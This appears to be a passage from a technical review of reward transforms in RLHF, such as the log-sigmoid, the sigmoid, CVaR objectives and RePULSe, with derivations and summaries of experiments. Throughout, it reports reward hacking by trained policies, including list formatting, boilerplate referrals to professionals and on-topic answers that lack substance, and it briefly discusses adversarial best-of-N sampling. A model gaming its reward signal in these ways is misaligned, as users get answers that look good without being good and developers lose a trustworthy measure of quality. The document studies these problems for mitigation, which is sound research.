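*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead uses a gate, which sets the whole reward to zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. The gate prevents lesser strengths, such as a friendly tone, from making up for an essential failure, but it gives every failing response the same reward. If all the sampled responses fail, the model learns nothing about which came closest, whereas the log-sigmoid still distinguishes between them.

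*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang et al., 2025) combines both ideas in a system with more than 10,000 rubrics. Improvements on a criterion bring diminishing returns above a threshold, and failing a critical criterion can cancel the rest of the reward. But the system also stretches differences between high scores, which works against the diminishing returns.

After training on about 5,000 examples, their 30-billion-parameter model improved from 65.3 to 70.5 on average across seven benchmarks of writing, emotional understanding and instruction following. The largest gain on one benchmark was 13 points, but the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell by 1.9. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) retested the model and also found gains on several open-ended benchmarks and losses on IFEval and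 a similar test. These figures are for the complete system, so they don't measure how much saturation contributed.

Huang and colleagues also describe a "seesaw effect" between types of task. Training only on rubrics for creativity and empathy lowered the IFEval score by 5.9 points, and training only on instruction-following rubrics lowered the score on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2. Saturating the scores within each rubric can't resolve this conflict, because the competing criteria belong to different prompts. Huang and colleagues instead trained first on instruction following and then on the more creative tasks.

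## Spread of quality, and the floor against the average

Competition between tasks limits what a concave transform can do, but another limit applies even to a single prompt and a single reward. Among policies at a given distance from the starting model, the ideal policy for the raw reward has the highest average reward. A transform can therefore raise the floor only if the developer accepts a lower average reward or lets the policy move further from the starting model.

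### Why the raw reward gives the highest average

Let R(π) be the average raw reward of a policy π. Let π_raw be the ideal policy for the raw reward at some KL coefficient γ, and let K be its KL divergence from the starting model. By definition, π_raw maximizes R(π) − γ KL(π ‖ π₀). For any other policy π with the same divergence K, it follows that

R(π) − γK ≤ R(π_raw) − γK.

The penalties cancel, which leaves R(π) ≤ R(π_raw). A policy that has moved less than K can't have a higher average either, because its penalty would also be smaller, so it would score higher than π_raw on the whole objective.

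We can also calculate the size of the shortfall. The proof of the ideal policy's form rewrote the objective as γ log Z − γ KL(π ‖ π*), so for two policies with the same divergence from the starting model,

R(π_raw) − R(π) = γ KL(π ‖ π_raw).

The more a policy differs from the raw-reward solution, the more average reward it loses. This also holds when R and K are averages over many prompts, as long as γ is the same for every prompt.

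The proof covers only ideal policies, and a real training run may fall short of the ideal. A transform that made training more stable could therefore reach a higher average in practice than the raw reward did. The proof also concerns R, the reward model's score, which can differ from real quality.

The same proof works for any other function in place of the raw reward, so a developer's choice of transform determines which average the ideal policy maximizes. At a given KL divergence, the ideal policy for the log-sigmoid has the highest average log σ(z), and the ideal policy for a reward that only penalizes bad answers gives the fewest bad answers.

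### Three answers at the same distance

Suppose the starting model gives the ruinous answer to the wine question 20% of the time, the sound one 60% and the polished one 20%, and their z values are −3, 0 and 3. At γ = 1, the log-sigmoid multiplies these probabilities by 0.047, 0.5 and 0.953. After rescaling, the ideal policy gives the three answers 1.9%, 60.0% and 38.1% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.20. The raw reward reaches the same divergence at γ ≈ 2.9.

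The table compares several ideal policies at this divergence. Its last column gives a common measure of the floor, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, here a tenth. For the raw reward, the worst tenth consists of all the ruinous answers (5.8% of all answers) and some sound ones (4.2%).

| Trained on | Ruinous | Sound | Polished | Mean z | Variance | Mean of worst tenth |
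|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0 | 3.60 | −3 |
| Raw reward, or sigmoid | 5.8% | 48.7% | 45.5% | 1.19 | 3.20 | −1.74 |
| Log-sigmoid | 1.9% | 60.0% | 38.1% | 1.09 | 2.42 | −0.57 |
| Only avoiding the ruinous answer | 0.4% | 74.7% | 24.9% | 0.73 | 1.74 | −0.13 |

Training with the log-sigmoid produces a third as many ruinous answers as training with the raw reward, and the mean is 0.11 points lower. The variance is also lower, but this is partly because there are fewer polished answers as well as fewer ruinous ones, so lower variance alone doesn't show that the floor has risen.

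The developer can instead let the policy move further. At a divergence of 0.24, the policy trained on the log-sigmoid matches the raw reward's mean of 1.19 and gives the ruinous answer only 1.2% of the time.

The sigmoid shares a row with the raw reward because its values at the three answers, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, are equally spaced. On these answers, it only rescales the raw reward, and matching the KL divergence removes the difference in scale. The two would differ if the answers were not symmetric around the reference.

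As in the earlier wine example, comparing the policies at equal γ would reverse the verdict. At γ = 1, the raw reward leaves only 0.2% ruinous answers, but at a divergence of 1.07. Once the log-sigmoid policy has moved equally far, its floor is again the better one:

| KL divergence | Ruinous, raw reward | Ruinous, log-sigmoid | Mean z, raw reward | Mean z, log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5.8% | 1.9% | 1.19 | 1.09 |
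| 0.50 | 2.0% | 0.05% | 1.85 | 1.81 |
| 1.07 | 0.2% | 0.0001% | 2.60 | 2.60 |

At the largest divergence, the better floor barely lowers the average score. This is partly because no answer in the example scores above 3, so both policies end up giving the polished answer nearly every time. A real model may keep producing responses with higher scores.

A normal distribution has no such ceiling. If the starting model's rewards for a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation s, training on the raw reward moves the whole distribution up by s√(2K) and leaves its shape unchanged, so the worst 1% of responses improve exactly as much as the average. With a concave transform, the variance stays the same or shrinks, by the Brascamp–Lieb inequality. We should therefore expect some narrowing from any concave transform, whether or not the reward model is accurate.

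Over many prompts, the transform also changes how far the policy moves on each one. Suppose a weak prompt has two equally likely answers at z = −4 and −3, and a strong prompt has two at 3 and 4. At an average divergence of 0.053, training on the raw reward raises the share of the better answer to 66% on both prompts. Training on the log-sigmoid raises it to 73% on the weak prompt and only 51% on the strong one.

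### The single-reward experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid on helpfulness and harmlessness separately, in early experiments with small models. They used datasets of human comparisons published by Anthropic, with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each dataset to train a 220-million-parameter reward model and the other half to train the policy, a very small version of Google's PaLM 2. Each run took 20,000 steps of PPO. They tried eight KL coefficients per reward for helpfulness and six for harmlessness, to cover a range of KL divergences.

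Wang and colleagues evaluated the results in two ways. First, they scored responses with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, and counted a response as a win if it scored above the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. Second, they used a larger PaLM 2 model to compare each response with one from the starting model. To keep the order of the two responses from affecting the result, they presented each pair in both orders, sampled eight verdicts for each order and took the majority.

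The transformed reward produced higher win rates than the raw reward under both judges and at every level of KL divergence. The paper gives these win rates only in charts.

These results are good evidence of better responses overall, but weak evidence about the floor, because the rate of beating the 85th percentile doesn't measure how often responses are bad. The helpfulness runs also used the 85th percentile as their reference in training, so the first test favours the transform, although Wang and colleagues report consistent results at other percentiles. The second judge didn't use a percentile, which makes its agreement more informative.

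One comparison of the spread of quality used a raw-reward policy and a log-sigmoid policy with about the same KL divergence, and gave both the same prompts. Each response's reward was measured from the starting model's median for that prompt. The log-sigmoid policy produced fewer responses with very low or very high rewards. The pattern was the same at several other KL divergences.

This is more direct evidence about the floor, but the scores came from the reward model used in training, so they can't show whether the worst responses really improved.

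A third test checked for shortcuts, habits that raise the score without improving the response. For helpfulness, the shortcut was formatting answers as lists. For harmlessness, it was advice to talk to a professional, which Wang and colleagues found to be the dominant topic in responses from a raw-reward policy at a KL divergence of about 14. They then counted responses containing words such as "therapist", "doctor" and "lawyer". Both shortcuts became common with the raw reward and were much rarer with the log-sigmoid.

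This supports the claim that saturation reduces reward hacking. But the second shortcut was found by studying raw-reward policies, and a log-sigmoid policy may use different shortcuts that this search would miss.

They also tested the two parts of the method separately on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected from the theory. Applying the log-sigmoid with a constant reference did worse than using the raw reward, so the benefit depends on a suitable reference as well as on the log-sigmoid.

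These results and the experiments that combined two properties are reasonable initial evidence for the log-sigmoid, although it did poorly in a later comparison with other curves.

### Bad outputs that training rarely samples

A transform can change how strongly training reacts to a bad response, but only if the model produces one during training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) argues that this limits both ordinary reinforcement learning and reward transforms. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad responses, so training has fewer chances to directly suppress those that remain.

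In one setting, each update uses 250 responses. If one response in 10,000 is bad, the model produces a bad one only about once in 40 updates.

Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to find low-reward responses. The target distribution for this sampler is

policy's probability × e^(−βr),

rescaled to add up to one, where β > 0. It favours responses that score badly but that the policy is still fairly likely to give. Each update then combines an ordinary REINFORCE step on the policy's own responses with a step that lowers the probability of the bad responses from the sampler.

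Zhao and colleagues derive a reward transform as a simplified version of this method. If the bad responses came from reweighting the policy's own samples, the two steps would be equivalent to training on the reward minus a multiple of e^(−βr). The multiple would be different for each prompt, because it includes the prompt's average of e^(−βr). Replacing it with a constant α gives

r − α e^(−βr),

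the curve that penalizes the worst responses ever more steeply. The best values of α were usually between 0.3 and 3. The paper's list of settings gives the best β as −0.3 to −1, but the formula requires the positive values 0.3 to 1.

If we drop the average for each prompt and don't use a reference response instead, the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards affects the size of the penalty. At β = 1, adding 1 point to all of a prompt's rewards divides the penalty by e.

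As with exponential utility, a single terrible response can also dominate an update, while most updates contain none.

The first experiment was small enough to calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly. DistilGPT2, a small early language model, completed the prompt "This man is a" with up to two tokens (words or parts of words). A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and an output was bad if it contained a token from a short list made up mostly of swear words. REINFORCE and PPO quickly lowered the probability of bad outputs, but then barely lowered it further. RePULSe kept lowering it and ended with a far lower probability than either, with almost the same average reward.

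The main experiments used larger models and a dataset of 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some designed to provoke harmful responses.

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| KL coefficient | 0.2 | 2 |
| Bad output | reward below −5 | reward below −7 |
| Random seeds | 10 | 5 |
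| Test responses per seed | 50,000 | 10,000 |

Zhao and colleagues plotted the share of bad outputs against the average return (reward minus the KL penalty). For each method, they drew a frontier through the settings that no other setting of that method beat on both measures. They gave every method the same number of samples, but RePULSe needs samples from two models, so its policy got half as many updates as the others.

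RePULSe still had the better frontier. In the smaller setting, its advantage appeared where bad outputs were rarest. The results were similar with CVaR in place of the share of bad outputs. CVaR here averages over the worst 0.01% of responses in the smaller setting and the worst 0.3% in the larger one. RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack with automatically generated prompt endings, but that test used only ten prompts.

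The frontier exists for the same reason as the trade-off at matched KL. The ideal policy for the raw reward has the highest return, and if the starting model sometimes gives bad outputs, so does the ideal policy. A policy with fewer bad outputs therefore has a lower return. Return subtracts a fixed multiple of the KL divergence instead of holding the divergence equal, so two policies with the same return may have moved different distances from the starting model.

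The evidence has several weak points. The reward model used in training also determined which outputs counted as bad. At a rate of one bad output in 10,000, the test in the smaller setting would contain only about five bad outputs per seed. RePULSe's advantage depended on training the policy nearly to convergence. With lower KL penalties, where the policy was still improving, the other methods performed much better than RePULSe because they made more updates.

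A transform can sometimes compensate for a shortage of bad samples by penalizing a broader class of outputs. In preliminary tests, Zhao and colleagues subtracted a constant from every reward below a threshold. A threshold of −3 reduced outputs with rewards below −5 more than a threshold of −5 did, assuming the paper omitted the minus signs. The researchers suspect that what the model learned from moderately bad outputs generalized to the worst ones.

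### Training for the worst outputs

Sometimes the developer knows how the worst outputs will matter. For example, an attacker may send the same harmful request N times and use the most harmful response. *InfAlign* derives the reward transform that gives the policy the highest win rate for a given KL penalty when the worst of its N samples is compared with the worst of N samples from the starting model.

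The transform applies to a response's quantile v, the share of the starting model's responses that it beats, instead of to z. Let F(v) be the share of the trained policy's responses at or below that quantile. The slope of the transform is then

N(1 − F(v))^(N − 1) × N(1 − v)^(N − 1).

The first factor reflects the chance that a response at v is the worst of the policy's N samples, which requires the other N − 1 to be better. The second is the probability density of the starting model's worst sample at v, where a small improvement could turn a loss into a win. Both factors fall as v rises, so the transform is concave. With N = 1, the slope is 1 everywhere and the best transform is the quantile itself.

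The transform and F depend on each other, so *InfAlign* computes both iteratively. A simpler curve, −e^(−10v), came close to the optimum for the worst of four samples.

Before any training, F(v) = v, so with N = 4, moving a response up by one percentile is worth 60 times as much at the 1st percentile as at the median. The log-sigmoid also gives more weight to improvements at low percentiles, but the effect is milder. If the starting model's rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and the reference is their 85th percentile, moving up by one percentile is worth 17 times as much at the 1st percentile as at the median. Most of this difference comes from the raw reward, because rewards are further apart in the tails, where responses are rare. The raw reward gives the same extra weight to improvements near the top, and the log-sigmoid's main effect is to remove it.

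*InfAlign* also tested the negative exponential on harmlessness, with a small PaLM 2 model as the policy. A larger reward model, not used in training, judged the responses. The transform raised worst-of-N win rates by up to 5% over the best existing method. This is direct evidence that a concave transform can help when the worst sample matters.

A developer can also maximize CVaR itself. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, do so using the formula

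CVaR = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[max(η − Z, 0)] },

where Z is the reward less the KL penalty and α is the fraction of worst outcomes to average over. For a fixed η, the expression in braces is the average of a concave transform of Z. It rises with slope 1/α below η and is flat above. At the maximum, η is the α-quantile of the policy's own outcomes. Maximizing CVaR is therefore like using a hard cap with a reference that rises as the policy improves, so the incentive to repair the worst responses never saturates.

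Their main contribution is a single model that lets users change α after training, but they also trained separate models with an earlier method that updates on the lowest-scoring samples. The next table compares two of these, one trained on the worst 10% of responses and the other on the worst 90%. The policy was Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Model trained on | Average of worst 20% | Average of worst 80% |
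|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | worst 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| | worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxic text | worst 10% | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| | worst 90% | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| Avoiding harmful answers | worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| | worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |

On the film reviews, training on the worst tenth made the floor much better and the result for the broader group slightly worse, as expected. The loss of 0.10 is uncertain because scores on this task had standard deviations of about 0.25 across five seeds. On the other two tasks, training on the worst tenth improved both measures. This doesn't contradict the proof, which compares ideal policies at the same divergence. The models trained on the worst tenth may have moved further from the starting model, or the others may have stopped short of their optimum.

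A larger experiment, reported in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, found a clearer trade-off. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to be helpful while limiting a separately learned cost for harmful responses. Their baseline, Safe RLHF, limits the average cost. Their method compares the whole distribution of costs with the starting model's and can give extra weight to the highest costs.

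Weights that correspond to CVaR lowered the highest costs relative to Safe RLHF and raised the share of safe responses from 93% to 97%, but the average cost was higher and the responses won fewer helpfulness comparisons. Weights that emphasized high costs less abruptly also improved safety, with little or no loss of helpfulness. As in the RePULSe experiments, the model that supplied the training signal also classified the responses as safe or unsafe.

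### Whether the lost points were worth having

One defence of the log-sigmoid is that its lower average reward doesn't reflect a real loss of quality. The raw reward gets its higher average from responses with very high scores, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can rank such responses reliably.

In the example at a divergence of 0.20, switching from the raw reward to the log-sigmoid replaces ruinous answers with sound ones in 3.9% of cases, and polished answers with sound ones in 7.4%. The reward model counts both steps as 3 points, so the measured average falls. Real average quality rises if going from sound to polished is worth less than about 52% of going from ruinous to sound. The defence can therefore hold even if high scores are meaningful, as long as they overstate the value of the step from sound to polished by enough.

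There are two reasons why they might. Polishing may be less useful to the user than saving the shirt, even if the reward model predicts people's preferences perfectly. Or the reward model may make mistakes, so that many answers it scores at 3 are no better than sound ones. The second reason applies only if the errors are worse at high scores than at low ones.

Random errors of the same size everywhere don't satisfy this condition. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and random noise, both normally distributed. A response with a very high or very low score is then probably closer to average quality than its score suggests. On average, true quality is a straight-line function of the score, so both steps in the example shrink by the same factor. The ideal policies treat responses with equal scores alike, so the raw-reward policy would still have the highest average true quality at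 a given KL divergence.

Some evidence suggests that the reward model's errors are worse among high-scoring responses. Wang and colleagues grouped responses by the training reward model's score and compared each group's scores with those from their larger reward model. The log-sigmoid reduced overoptimization most clearly in the high-scoring groups. However, the larger model may share some of the smaller one's errors.

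Experiments by Gao and colleagues also suggest that reward-model errors do not shrink all score differences equally. If they did, the gold score should have kept rising with the training score, but it rose and then fell. Training also creates an asymmetry by moving the policy towards unfamiliar responses with high scores, where the reward model has had little data to learn from, and away from responses with low scores.

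Low scores are also hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues found that nonsensical or irrelevant text typically gets a low reward, so after reading samples they set their thresholds at −5 and −7 to avoid counting much of it as egregiously bad. On ordinary prompts, the sampler they trained to find low-reward responses tended to produce nonsense instead of anything dangerous. A moderately low score can therefore mean that a response is harmful or merely useless, and the reward model may sometimes score a good answer too low.

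The case for the transform is weaker if the reward model gives low scores to sound answers. If half the answers it scores at −3 are actually sound, avoiding answers with that score brings only half the benefit. The transform then raises real average quality only if improving an answer from sound to polished is worth less than about 26% as much as improving one from ruinous to sound.

These errors matter even more for curves that get steeper at low rewards. If a response deserves a reward of −3 but gets −5, the exponential penalty at β = 1 becomes more than seven times as large.

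## Concave, S-shaped and linear rewards compared

If a reward model's low scores are as unreliable as its high ones, a developer might prefer a curve that flattens at both ends, such as the sigmoid transform, u(z) = σ(z). Comparing the sigmoid with the log-sigmoid helps to show whether concavity is useful over the whole range of rewards or only at the top, where both curves flatten.

The slopes show where the two curves differ:

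| z | Slope of the log-sigmoid | Slope of the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The two transforms flatten almost identically at very high scores, but well below the reference only the log-sigmoid still rewards improvement at close to full strength. If policies trained with the two transforms differ greatly, the cause should be either how training treats weaker responses or something other than the shape of the curves.

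### The sigmoid against eight other rewards

Fu and colleagues hold that the reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. They therefore recommend the sigmoid of the centred reward, which they call Preference as Reward.

The first principle comes from PPO's use of a critic, a second network trained to predict the total reward that a partly written response will earn. PPO calculates advantages from these predictions. Because the critic minimizes squared error, very large rewards can dominate its training, and its inaccurate predictions then cause oversized policy updates. In the paper's runs, the critic's loss was more stable with the sigmoid than with the raw reward.

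The sigmoid fits the second principle because the policy starts as a copy of the model that generates the reference responses. The policy's rewards therefore begin near z = 0, where the sigmoid is steepest, and reach the flat part only as the policy improves.

The log-sigmoid satisfies the first principle as stated in a 2025 abstract by Fu and colleagues, which requires only that the reward have an upper bound. The current version of the paper requires a bounded reward, which rules out the log-sigmoid because it has no lower bound.

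A theorem in the paper supports the first principle. If the reward at every token lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 − d)², where d is the discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. The experiments used d = 0.999, so the bound is one million, which is far too loose to be useful.

The sigmoid reward is given once, at the end of the response, and lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 1/4. Suppose a prompt's responses are equally likely to have z = −8 or z = 2. The variance is then 25 for the raw reward, 15.5 for the log-sigmoid and 0.19 for the sigmoid.

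The main comparison used Gemma2-2B and about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of compared responses. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses and trained a reward model, which picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. They then ran PPO for one pass through the prompts with a KL coefficient of 0.005. The sigmoid reward was an average over ten reference responses from the starting model.

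Four of the eight alternatives reshape or rescale the reward:

- the log-sigmoid, with the 85th percentile as the reference
- min-max scaling, which maps the lowest reward seen so far to 0 and the highest to 1
- clipping at one standard deviation either side of the running mean
- subtracting the running mean and dividing by the running standard deviation.

Three others change the reward model itself. One averages the weights of five reward models, another separates length from quality, and the third penalizes large scores during the reward model's training. The remaining one is the raw reward.

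DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, judged the trained models' responses against the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives length-controlled win rates, which correct for judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Clipping | 0.0% |

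The sigmoid's lead over min-max scaling is small. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 1.6 points from sampling alone, and repeated training runs would probably add more variation. The gap between the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid is much too large for sampling error to explain.

### What the flat top contributes

Clipping and min-max scaling both bound the reward, but clipping was the worst method in the table and min-max scaling was nearly the best, so a bound alone does not ensure good results. Clipping likely failed in part because its upper limit follows the running mean. The limit rises as the policy finds responses with higher scores, so the policy always has an incentive to raise the score further.

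Min-max scaling with fixed limits is linear. Dividing the reward by the range between the limits has the same effect on the ideal policy as multiplying the KL coefficient γ by that range. If the scores span 20 points, a coefficient of 0.005 on the scaled reward acts like 0.1 on the raw reward. Much of the benefit of min-max scaling may therefore come from a stronger KL penalty and smaller targets for the critic.

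A stronger KL penalty doesn't seem to explain all of the sigmoid's benefit. When Fu and colleagues trained on the raw reward with a KL coefficient of 0.1, the policy reached about the same reward-model score as the sigmoid policy but consistently had a lower win rate. Centring doesn't explain it either, because the centred reward without the sigmoid did much worse.

Fu and colleagues found that a simple ceiling, which replaces the raw reward r with min(r, 5), also reduced reward hacking. Lowering the ceiling had a similar effect to raising the KL coefficient. Because the capped reward is concave and has no lower bound, this result supports flattening the reward at the top but not at the bottom.

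Fu and colleagues also compared the reward model's predicted probability of beating the reference with the win rate that DeepSeek-V3 measured. The two rose together until the prediction reached about 0.8, after which the measured win rate fell. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to z = 1.4, so high scores stopped being informative only slightly above the reference. The sigmoid policy largely avoided this decline because its predicted probability stayed lower.

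The ideal policy for the sigmoid would still have exploited the reward model. At γ = 0.005, it favours a response with a predicted probability of 1 over one at 0.8 by a factor of e^40, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. The protection must therefore come from how training proceeds. As the sigmoid's slope falls, the incentive to exploit the reward model weakens relative to the KL penalty and the noise in the updates, and the developer stops training before the policy reaches that optimum.

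The results were similar when Fu and colleagues trained the three best methods for a second pass through the data. The win rates of min-max scaling and of the averaged reward model declined, while the sigmoid's stayed high. The researchers describe this as delaying reward hacking, and "delaying" fits the calculation better than "preventing" would.

They also varied the number of reference responses per prompt. Training curves with one reference were nearly the same as with ten. A sigmoid of the uncentred reward did much worse, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' result for a constant reference.

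### Other models and training algorithms

Fu and colleagues then compared the sigmoid with the raw reward on four models, using about 43,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They trained with PPO, GRPO and A2C. A2C is a simpler relative of PPO that also has a critic but doesn't clip updates. They used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. The percentages in the table are approximate win rates against the starting model.

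| Model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Raw declines late in training, sigmoid keeps improving | Raw falls to 40%, sigmoid ends near 74% | Both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Raw falls to zero, sigmoid stable | Raw falls to zero, sigmoid avoids the collapse | Mild late decline in both |
| Llama3.1-8B | Raw collapses, sigmoid stays above 60% | Both stable | Raw ends at 52%, sigmoid at 62% |
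| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improve gradually | Both stable, with little gain | Raw ends at 84%, sigmoid at 81% |

When training on the raw reward failed, the responses were often on topic but lacked the right content. For example, one policy, given a prompt to compare the cost of a Caribbean holiday with that of a trip to Las Vegas, produced praise for the beaches and scuba diving but no prices.

The sigmoid helped most where the raw reward failed badly, and most of those failures happened with PPO or A2C. GRPO may have been more stable because it has no critic for large rewards to disturb. Its group normalization also undoes much of the sigmoid's saturation. Either could explain why the sigmoid helped less with GRPO. Running GRPO without group normalization would help separate these explanations, because it would keep the saturation and still have no critic.

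The results for Qwen3-4B-Base suggest that the benefit also depends on the starting model. Fu and colleagues suspect that this model's earlier training on reasoning made it less sensitive to the shape of the reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward to reshape, reached a win rate of about 74% on Llama3.1-8B, compared with 62% for the sigmoid under GRPO. However, DPO's responses scored lower with the reward model.

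To check the GPT-5-nano judge, two of the paper's authors compared 200 pairs of responses, each with one from a sigmoid policy and one from its starting model. One author preferred the policy's response in 70% of pairs and the other in 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%. They agreed with each other on 78% of pairs and with the judge on about 75%. This makes the judge's overall win rates more credible, but it can't confirm the ranking of the methods because the check included no responses from policies trained with the raw reward or the log-sigmoid.

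Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve peak performance, measured by the win rate of the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training). Its main advantage is that a developer can stop at a wider range of points in training and still get a good model. A developer who can reliably evaluate every checkpoint benefits much less.

### Why the log-sigmoid did badly

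Both papers found that the log-sigmoid beats the raw reward, but their results differ on whether training on it improves the model. It clearly did in Wang and colleagues' experiments, whereas Fu and colleagues' trained policy lost to its starting model slightly more often than it won. The comparison with the sigmoid covers only one small model and one dataset, because the experiments on other models left out the log-sigmoid.

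Some of the sigmoid's advantage comes from the choice of test. The average of σ(z) over responses is the predicted win rate against the starting model, and AlpacaEval measured the actual win rate against the same model. Training with the log-sigmoid sacrifices some of that win rate to avoid bad responses. But with an accurate reward model, both transforms should raise the win rate above 50%, so the 47.6% result points to reward hacking or unstable training.

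One possible cause is that the log-sigmoid has no lower bound. A response at z = −10 gets a transformed reward of −10 from the log-sigmoid and almost 0 from the sigmoid. A few such responses could disturb the critic, which would affect the advantages of other responses. However, Wang and colleagues also used PPO and did not have this problem, and the simple ceiling helped even though it has no lower bound either. Very low scores should also become rarer as the policy improves.

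Late saturation is another possible cause. With γ = 0.005, the log-sigmoid starts to saturate only near z = 5.3, far above the point where the reward model's predictions went wrong. The table shows how strongly the ideal policy favours a response at z = 5 over one at z = 3.

| γ | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.02 | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| 0.005 | about 4,300 | about 3,450 |

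Wang and colleagues used larger coefficients in their helpfulness runs, where the incentive to pursue very high scores is much weaker. Late saturation could therefore explain why the log-sigmoid protected the policy in their experiments but not in the later ones. It can't explain why the sigmoid did so much better at the same γ, because the two curves are nearly the same at high scores.

The different references might explain that. The sigmoid compared each response with ordinary responses from the starting model, while the log-sigmoid compared it with their 85th percentile. Suppose the starting model's rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and two responses score 3 and 5 points above its average. If the sigmoid's reference is the average, the z values are 3 and 5, and the factor is 3,450, as before. For the log-sigmoid, the z values are 1.96 and 3.96, and the factor is about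 6 billion. At the lower-scoring response, the log-sigmoid's slope is 2.7 times the sigmoid's.

The shared KL coefficient adds to this difference. For an average response at the start of training, the slope in this example is 0.74 for the log-sigmoid and 0.25 for the sigmoid, so the log-sigmoid reward counts about three times as much relative to the KL penalty. The log-sigmoid policy may therefore have moved further from the reference model by the end of the run. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing policies at similar KL divergences.

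These explanations are untested, and several may be true at once. Giving both transforms the same references and comparing the policies at matched KL would show how much of the gap comes from the transforms' shapes. Adding a lower limit to the log-sigmoid, for example at −5, would test whether extreme penalties had disturbed the critic. Without these tests, the result is a good reason not to use the log-sigmoid with a very small KL coefficient and a high reference, but only weak evidence against concavity below the reference.

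### When the reward is a log-probability ratio

Some methods train the policy directly on labelled examples, without a reward model. They apply a curve to the policy's own log-probability ratio,

log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

which measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of an example. Several papers call this ratio an implied reward and compare curves of different shapes on it.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from prospect theory and use examples that annotators have labelled desirable or undesirable. For a desirable example, the value to maximize is

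σ(β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − k)),

where β sets how soon the curve flattens and k is a reference point, an estimate of the policy's overall KL divergence. For an undesirable example, the expression inside the sigmoid changes sign. The method therefore raises the probability of desirable examples and lowers that of undesirable ones, and loses interest in an example once the policy has moved far enough on it.

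To test the effect of the sigmoid's shape, they replaced it with other functions when training a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| KTO with the sigmoid | 53.5 | 52.6 |
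| KTO with the log-sigmoid | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with the sigmoid, desirable examples weighted double | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |

The fully concave version, the log-sigmoid, scored 11.0 points lower than the sigmoid on GSM8K and 9.4 points lower on BIG-Bench Hard. It scored within half a point of the sigmoid on two other benchmarks, which test general knowledge and programming. Doubling the weight on desirable examples lowered scores almost as much as changing the shape did, so the log-sigmoid might have done better with settings tuned for it.

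Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the sigmoid helps by limiting the effect of noisy labels. If the policy gives a very low probability to an example labeled desirable, the label may be wrong. The sigmoid is nearly flat there, so the example hardly affects the update, whereas the log-sigmoid gives it nearly full weight. They also point out that the sigmoid can keep the policy from learning examples that are correct but hard to learn.

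Li and colleagues adapted the method to image generators as Diffusion-KTO and compared the sigmoid with a concave curve, log σ(x), and a convex one, −log σ(−x). They trained Stable Diffusion v1-5 on images that users had preferred or rejected. The sigmoid gave the highest average PickScore, a model's prediction of which images people will prefer.

They also ran a small experiment in which the "images" were points on a plane. Desirable points clustered around one location and undesirable points around another nearby. With the concave curve, the model avoided the undesirable points so strongly that its samples also drifted away from the desirable ones. With the convex curve, its samples stayed close to the desirable points but included some undesirable ones. The sigmoid produced a compromise between the two. Li and colleagues still consider the choice of curve an open question.

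*Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests all three of these curves and a clipped straight line as the weight given to each preference pair in the update. The clipped line beat the three curves, which seems to point to a different conclusion, but the weight is the slope of the training objective, not the objective itself. It depends on the margin m, which measures how much more training has improved the model's fit to the preferred image than to the rejected one. Ordinary DPO uses the weight σ(−m), which is the slope of log σ(m), so the option with the S-shaped weight has a fully concave objective.

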